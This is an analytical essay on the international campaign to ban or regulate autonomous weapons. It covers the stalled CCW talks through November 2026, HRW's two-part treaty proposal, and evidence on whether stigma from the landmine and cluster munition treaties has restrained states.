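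The conference ended on 17 December without an agreement to negotiate. HRW blamed mainly Russia, the United States, India and Israel. The United States had proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, but the proposal won little support. Members settled on ten days of talks in 2022, subject to funding, to "consider proposals" and develop possible measures. Three days later, in a press release from Human Rights Watch (2021), Goose said the failure showed "countries need to pursue a different avenue to prohibit these weapons systems".

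His second track, work on the incendiary weapons protocol, had also failed. CCW members put the protocol on their agenda in 2016 but removed it two years later after a few states objected. In 2021 Ireland proposed informal consultations on it, and Russia and Cuba blocked even those. Goose took this as further proof that the CCW could not deal with humanitarian problems.

*Crunch Time* describes two alternatives. One was an independent process like those that banned mines and cluster munitions. It would give campaigners nearly the same access as states and might be finished in months. The other was the UN General Assembly, which has almost every country as a member and decides by majority. In 2016 the Assembly had voted 113 to 35 to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and states adopted the text the next year by 122 votes to 1. A treaty from the Assembly would carry the UN's authority,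 so opponents would find it harder to dismiss. But campaigners had no access to the working groups that negotiated the nuclear text, and it had taken years to get that far.

HRW leaned toward the independent process, and *An Agenda for Action*, its 40-page report of November 2022, repeated the case for leaving the CCW. Speaking about the report, Docherty said that the longer the issue stayed stuck, the more time developers would have to perfect the weapons and make them commercially viable, Common Dreams reported. The precedents show that a majority of states can write a treaty without the major powers. But the nuclear treaty is an awkward precedent for the campaign, because every nuclear-armed state voted against the 2016 resolution or abstained, and the treaty therefore binds mostly countries that had no nuclear weapons to give up.

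### From a total ban to a two-part treaty

The proposed treaty had also changed. Instead of a total ban, *Crunch Time* proposed rules for every weapon that selects and attacks targets based on sensor data. States would accept a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. They would ban systems that by their nature operate without such control, and any autonomous weapon that targets people. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, but states would have to ensure they were used only with meaningful human control.

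The ban Goose usually called for would have covered the tank-hunting weapon in the empty desert. Under the two-part model, that weapon might be lawful, because it does not target people and the commander has limited where and for how long it can attack. It might be illegal if the commander let it roam for a week near villages. A machine gun that used sensors to find and shoot soldiers by itself would be illegal anywhere.

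The Red Cross and the wider campaign proposed frameworks similar to HRW's model in 2021. A group that included Argentina, the Philippines and Uruguay wanted to prohibit systems that were fully autonomous, antipersonnel or too unpredictable. Governments that wanted to keep missile defenses and similar systems could still support HRW's model. By HRW's count, 40 countries had called for new law to ban and restrict autonomous weapons by December 2021, although China wanted to ban only their use.

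The model gives up some of what had attracted Goose to a total ban, which would make any use a violation. For the regulated weapons, inspectors or courts would again have to determine how a particular commander had used a particular system. The ban on targeting people keeps a clear rule for the weapons that raise the moral objection most directly. It is unclear how much of the change was Goose's doing. After the 2021 conference he still spoke of prohibiting the weapons, while the detailed proposal appears in HRW's joint work with Harvard.

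### The General Assembly and the 2026 conference

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to ask the secretary-general for a report on states' views on autonomous weapons. A year later it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations in New York. Russia opposed both resolutions but could not veto them. Neither resolution created a treaty or a mandate to negotiate one, and many governments still hoped to get a mandate from the CCW.

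Goose stepped down as head of the Arms Division in April 2024, between those two votes. Others led the later phase, including Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of the coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots. In August 2026 the coalition counted 130 countries in favor of a binding agreement. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) reports that more than 70 countries, including 66 CCW members, were ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft text. The draft did not include the ban on antipersonnel systems, so even a quick agreement would have lacked a central part of the treaty the campaigners wanted.

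The group finished its work in early September. Its final report did not reflect all the progress made in the talks, but the adopted text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Whether negotiations would start then depended on the review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch them.

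Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. It held up formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). The United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines (NPR, *Killer robots*, 2026). Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. Reuters counted about 100 countries that wanted them (*Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*, 2026).

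The most detailed account of the drafting comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter from Lex International, which campaigns for such rules. A majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening delegates had bracketed the key words as disputed, and someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday night the treaty's supporters gave up the word "protocol" and then any commitment that the result would be binding. Under the text at about two in the morning, states would still negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly refused both that phrase and "negotiate". By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

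The final decision, announced on Saturday 21 November, was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass could look half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The favorable reading has some merit, because the expert group's previous task was to formulate only "a set of elements of an instrument", and governments have now agreed to work on the instrument itself. But they may end up with voluntary guidelines, and any one of them can still block the text. HRW called the result "disappointing", according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

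Some campaigners reached the conclusion that Goose had reached five years earlier. The Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with the dangers of AI, said in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) that supporters must "take the issue elsewhere". The CCW does offer one way around a single objector. Stop Killer Robots explained in a paper before the conference that, under Article 8, any member can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN must call a negotiating conference if a majority of members agree. A majority is 65 states, and 66 had said they were ready to negotiate on the draft text. But those states had only endorsed a text, and some might hesitate to force a conference on Russia and the United States. Stop Killer Robots also didn't say in its paper whether a majority could adopt a protocol once the conference met.

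## Does the landmine strategy suit autonomous weapons?

In the strategy Goose carried over from mines and cluster munitions, campaigners put governments under pressure by making the public recoil from a weapon. The governments that are already willing then write a treaty without waiting for the others. The treaty is meant to stigmatize the weapon, and the stigma is meant to restrain even countries that stay out. Goose told AI researchers in 2015 that stigma "has a powerful effect even on those who have not yet formally joined", because they risk international condemnation if they use or make the weapon.

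A treaty's effect on countries that don't join matters more for autonomous weapons than it did for mines. A mine treaty without the major powers could still eliminate other countries' stockpiles. But several of the countries most able to build autonomous weapons resist binding rules. A treaty without them would remove few weapons directly, so most of its value would have to come from stigma.

### How the three weapons differ

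| | Antipersonnel mines | Cluster munitions | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object or function? | An object | An object, though governments disputed which versions to ban | A function that engineers can add to many weapons |
| Visible victims at the start? | Yes, in many countries | Yes, including in Kosovo and Lebanon | No |
| Military value | Limited, though armies once thought mines indispensable | Disputed, but both sides in Ukraine use them | High and probably rising |
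| Can outsiders see a violation? | Usually, because mines stay in the ground | Usually, because the remains are distinctive | Rarely, because a remotely controlled weapon can look the same |
| Who must join for the treaty to matter? | Affected countries benefit even if rivals stay out | Much the same, though the large users matter more | Countries with advanced programs, because each fears falling behind |

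Most of the difficulty is that autonomy is a function, while the bans on mines and blinding lasers covered categories of weapon. In *How (not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compare the campaign with those two earlier ones. They point out that the same weapon may act autonomously at one moment and not at the next, and that engineers will soon be able to make autonomy an option in almost any weapon. Stigma depends on a clear line between what is forbidden and what is allowed. Mines allowed such a line because people can generally agree on whether a device is one.

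Goose had addressed part of this problem in 2017, when he and Wareham wrote in Human Rights Watch's *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* that mines are generally considered automatic, not autonomous. A mine responds predictably to a simple trigger, whereas an autonomous weapon would have more freedom to determine its actions in an open setting. That explains why a ban on killer robots need not cover mines. But two of the article's examples support Rosert and Sauer. The Netherlands said that the level of automation in its Goalkeeper naval guns and Patriot missiles depends on the threat and the time available to respond. A developer of South Korea's sentry gun said that the original version could fire by itself, but that all the customers had asked for safeguards. In such cases much the same hardware can work with or without a person in charge, so a treaty could not simply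 order its members to destroy it.

The campaign against mines also had field hospital records and photographs of people who had lost limbs. Rosert and Sauer note that the campaign against autonomous weapons had no such images, and that the weapons would not cause a characteristic injury. Someone killed by an autonomous drone would have the same wounds as someone killed by a piloted one. Even after such weapons had killed people, campaigners would have to prove that no person had chosen the target.

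Armies once considered mines indispensable. Campaigners answered with studies that found mines had little effect on the outcome of wars, which made it easier for governments to give them up. Studies of autonomous weapons seem unlikely to reach the same conclusion, because the weapons' military advantages will probably grow as the technology improves.

Countries would also have different reasons to join a treaty on autonomous weapons than they had to join the mine treaty. A country that joins the mine treaty clears its own land and protects its own people, whatever its rivals do. With autonomous weapons, Goose largely feared an arms race, and a treaty would do little to slow one if the countries competing to build the weapons stayed out.

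### What Rosert and Sauer advised

Rosert and Sauer concluded that the campaign had copied too much from its predecessors. They thought its methods of winning people over had transferred well. The campaign had the backing of influential organizations, had taught diplomats the subject, and had mobilized technical experts. They were more critical of its arguments and its plans for a treaty. The name "killer robots" was dramatic, but it made the issue sound like science fiction and helped opponents dismiss the talks as premature.

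Neither scholar was hostile to the cause. Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, one of the campaign's founding groups, and in *Stepping back from the brink* he called regulation difficult but "imperative and feasible".

They suggested three changes. The campaign should rely less on the argument that the weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers, which might no longer hold if the machines improve, and more on human dignity. It should call for a duty to keep human control instead of a ban on a category of weapon. It should also stay in the CCW but challenge the custom of deciding by consensus, which they said the convention does not strictly require.

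Goose needed the advice about dignity less than the wider campaign did, since he had long put the moral objection first. The campaign was already moving toward a duty of control. Rosert and Sauer acknowledged that the campaign had adopted the idea in a 2019 paper on the elements of a treaty, and in October 2020 Human Rights Watch's *Robots Aren't Better Soldiers than Humans* referred to a treaty to "prohibit and restrict" killer robots. The two-part proposal of 2021 developed this further. By Goose's own theory, however, the change weakens the treaty's stigma, because it is harder to make people recoil from the misuse of a lawful weapon than from the weapon itself.

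The sharper disagreement was about where to negotiate. Rosert and Sauer thought it was too early to leave the CCW. They wrote that, in theory, a new norm starts to spread quickly once about a third of all states support it, including influential ones. In 2020 only 30 states supported a ban, and none had taken the lead as Canada and Norway had in the earlier campaigns. HRW wanted to leave by the end of 2021. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* noted that the mine and cluster munition campaigns had each left after one failed review conference, while this campaign had stayed for two.

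Support for a binding agreement has since grown to well over a third of all states, although endorsing one is much easier for a government than hosting negotiations that Russia and the United States oppose. The reform that Rosert and Sauer recommended looks no closer, since the review conference in November 2026 kept to consensus. The case for leaving is therefore stronger than when they wrote, but a treaty made elsewhere would depend on stigma to influence the governments that stayed away.

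### Has stigma restrained anyone?

Rosert and Sauer wrote in 2021 that the mine treaty had almost completely halted the use, production and trade of antipersonnel mines, and they cited research crediting it with influence over countries that had never joined. That description is now out of date, although 94 members had finished destroying their stocks by 2025, a total of more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor (2025). Twelve countries, all outside the treaty, remained on the Monitor's list of producers. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing mines, but the other eight had not promised to stop for good.

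The cluster munition treaty has also changed what its members do. DanChurchAid, a Danish aid group that clears mines, counts 112 members, 42 of which have destroyed their declared stocks. No member is confirmed to have used the weapons since governments adopted the treaty in May 2008, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026). But a review document from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) reports that new members are joining more slowly.

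Most of these figures concern treaty members, which have a legal duty to comply. Goose's claim was about countries outside the treaty, and the United States used to be his best example. Abramson reports that it had used antipersonnel mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, had stopped making them, and was the largest funder of mine clearance. It also transferred none until 2024. The treaty may have helped sustain this restraint, but it can't have started all of it, because the United States had suspended exports in 1992, five years before the treaty existed.

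The restraint gave way during the war in Ukraine. Between July 2023 and October 2024, the United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions States Should Uphold Ban Treaty* (2025). It announced two transfers of antipersonnel mines in November and December 2024. A year later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the Biden administration's limits on where American forces could use mines. In 2026, the United States and Türkiye both disclosed plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine.

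Russia's conduct supports Goose's claim even less. The country has laid antipersonnel mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022, and Human Rights Watch (2025) found that Russian forces had modified commercial drones to scatter them around Kherson.

The withdrawals from the mine treaty damage the theory more, because those governments had already renounced the weapon. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, and each exit took effect six months later. Lebanon joined in 2026, and the treaty had 162 members that November, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by MAG, a British mine clearance charity.

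Some of the departing countries intend to rearm on a large scale. Norwegian People's Aid says that Poland plans to acquire nearly 15 million mines from domestic producers and that Finland has announced plans to make a million from 2028, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). Poland's purchase alone would equal more than a quarter of all the mines treaty members had destroyed by 2025. Raymond Johansen, who heads Norwegian People's Aid, said the weapons have very little use in modern war and harm almost only civilians. Campaigners won that argument in the 1990s, but governments that fear a Russian invasion no longer accept it.

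Condemnation did not deter Lithuania either. On 6 March 2025 it became the first member to leave the cluster munition treaty, and at least 47 countries condemned its exit, according to Cluster Munition Monitor (2025). Less than four months later, Lithuania gave notice that it would leave the mine treaty too.

Ukraine couldn't withdraw, because the mine treaty bars withdrawal during a war. On 21 July 2025 Ukraine announced instead that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty does not allow either. Members rejected the suspension at their meeting that December but expressed only "regret" over the five withdrawals, and some delegations acknowledged the departing countries' security concerns. New Zealand, speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said the text was too weak. HRW's Mark Hiznay had asked governments to be "loud and clear" in condemning the withdrawals. Stigma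 depends on governments being willing to shame one another, and many were evidently reluctant to shame countries that feared an invasion.

Casualty figures are harder to interpret. Landmine Monitor recorded 6,279 people killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants in 2024. The total rose to 6,929 in 2025, the highest since 2020, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributed the rise partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. But most of the increase came from Syria, where the count went from 1,015 to 1,602. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, who helped write the Monitor, told the Associated Press that Syrians returning home after the war were driving the figure there, according to The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Many of those casualties come from mines and explosives left by earlier fighting, so they are poor evidence that the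 stigma against mines is weakening now. The rise in recorded casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines, which tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540, is more troubling.

The figures for cluster munitions reflect current use more directly. These weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, and 946 of the casualties came from attacks rather than leftover submunitions, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026). At least 927 of the casualties were in Ukraine. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) adds that Thailand used the weapons against Cambodia in 2025 and that Iran used them repeatedly against Israel in 2026. Neither Thailand nor Iran belonged to the treaty.

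### A treaty without Russia and the United States

The record supports a narrower claim than Goose's. Most countries that join a ban obey it, and some that don't join still avoid the weapon while they have little need for it. But stigma did not stop Russia or Ukraine from using cluster munitions once they were fighting a major war, and fear of such a war led five members to leave the mine treaty. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in.

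As with Goose's 2007 count of governments laying mines, nobody can tell how much of the restraint came from the treaty. Even a country that held back during a war might have done so for military reasons. The record therefore shows that stigma did not restrain governments in some of the cases where they most wanted the weapon, but it can't prove that stigma failed overall.

Stigma would probably be harder to maintain against autonomous weapons than against landmines. Finland might want mines to slow an invasion whether or not Russia lays any. But an army that keeps a person in charge of its weapons might lose to one that does not, so each side would have a stronger reason to adopt autonomous weapons if the other did. Violations would also be harder to condemn. HRW relied partly on photographs and videos from social media to track the use of mines by Ukrainian forces, but a video of a drone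 strike would rarely show whether a person had chosen the target.

Campaigners have responded to the setbacks by changing their tactics. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) recommends new approaches to messaging, partnerships and targets while keeping the method's basic principles. Voluntary guidelines from the CCW, the alternative to a treaty among willing states, would not bind even the countries that want a ban.

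A treaty made without Russia and the United States could still affect companies and investors. Goose and Wareham reported in 2017 that Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian company, had pledged not to make weapons that remove humans from the decision to fire. The ethics council of Norway's government pension fund, then worth $830 billion, was considering whether investing in companies that made such weapons would violate the fund's principles. A treaty would give investors a clearer rule, even for companies in countries that had not joined. That might make the weapons more expensive to develop, but large arms manufacturers with guaranteed military customers could probably bear the cost.
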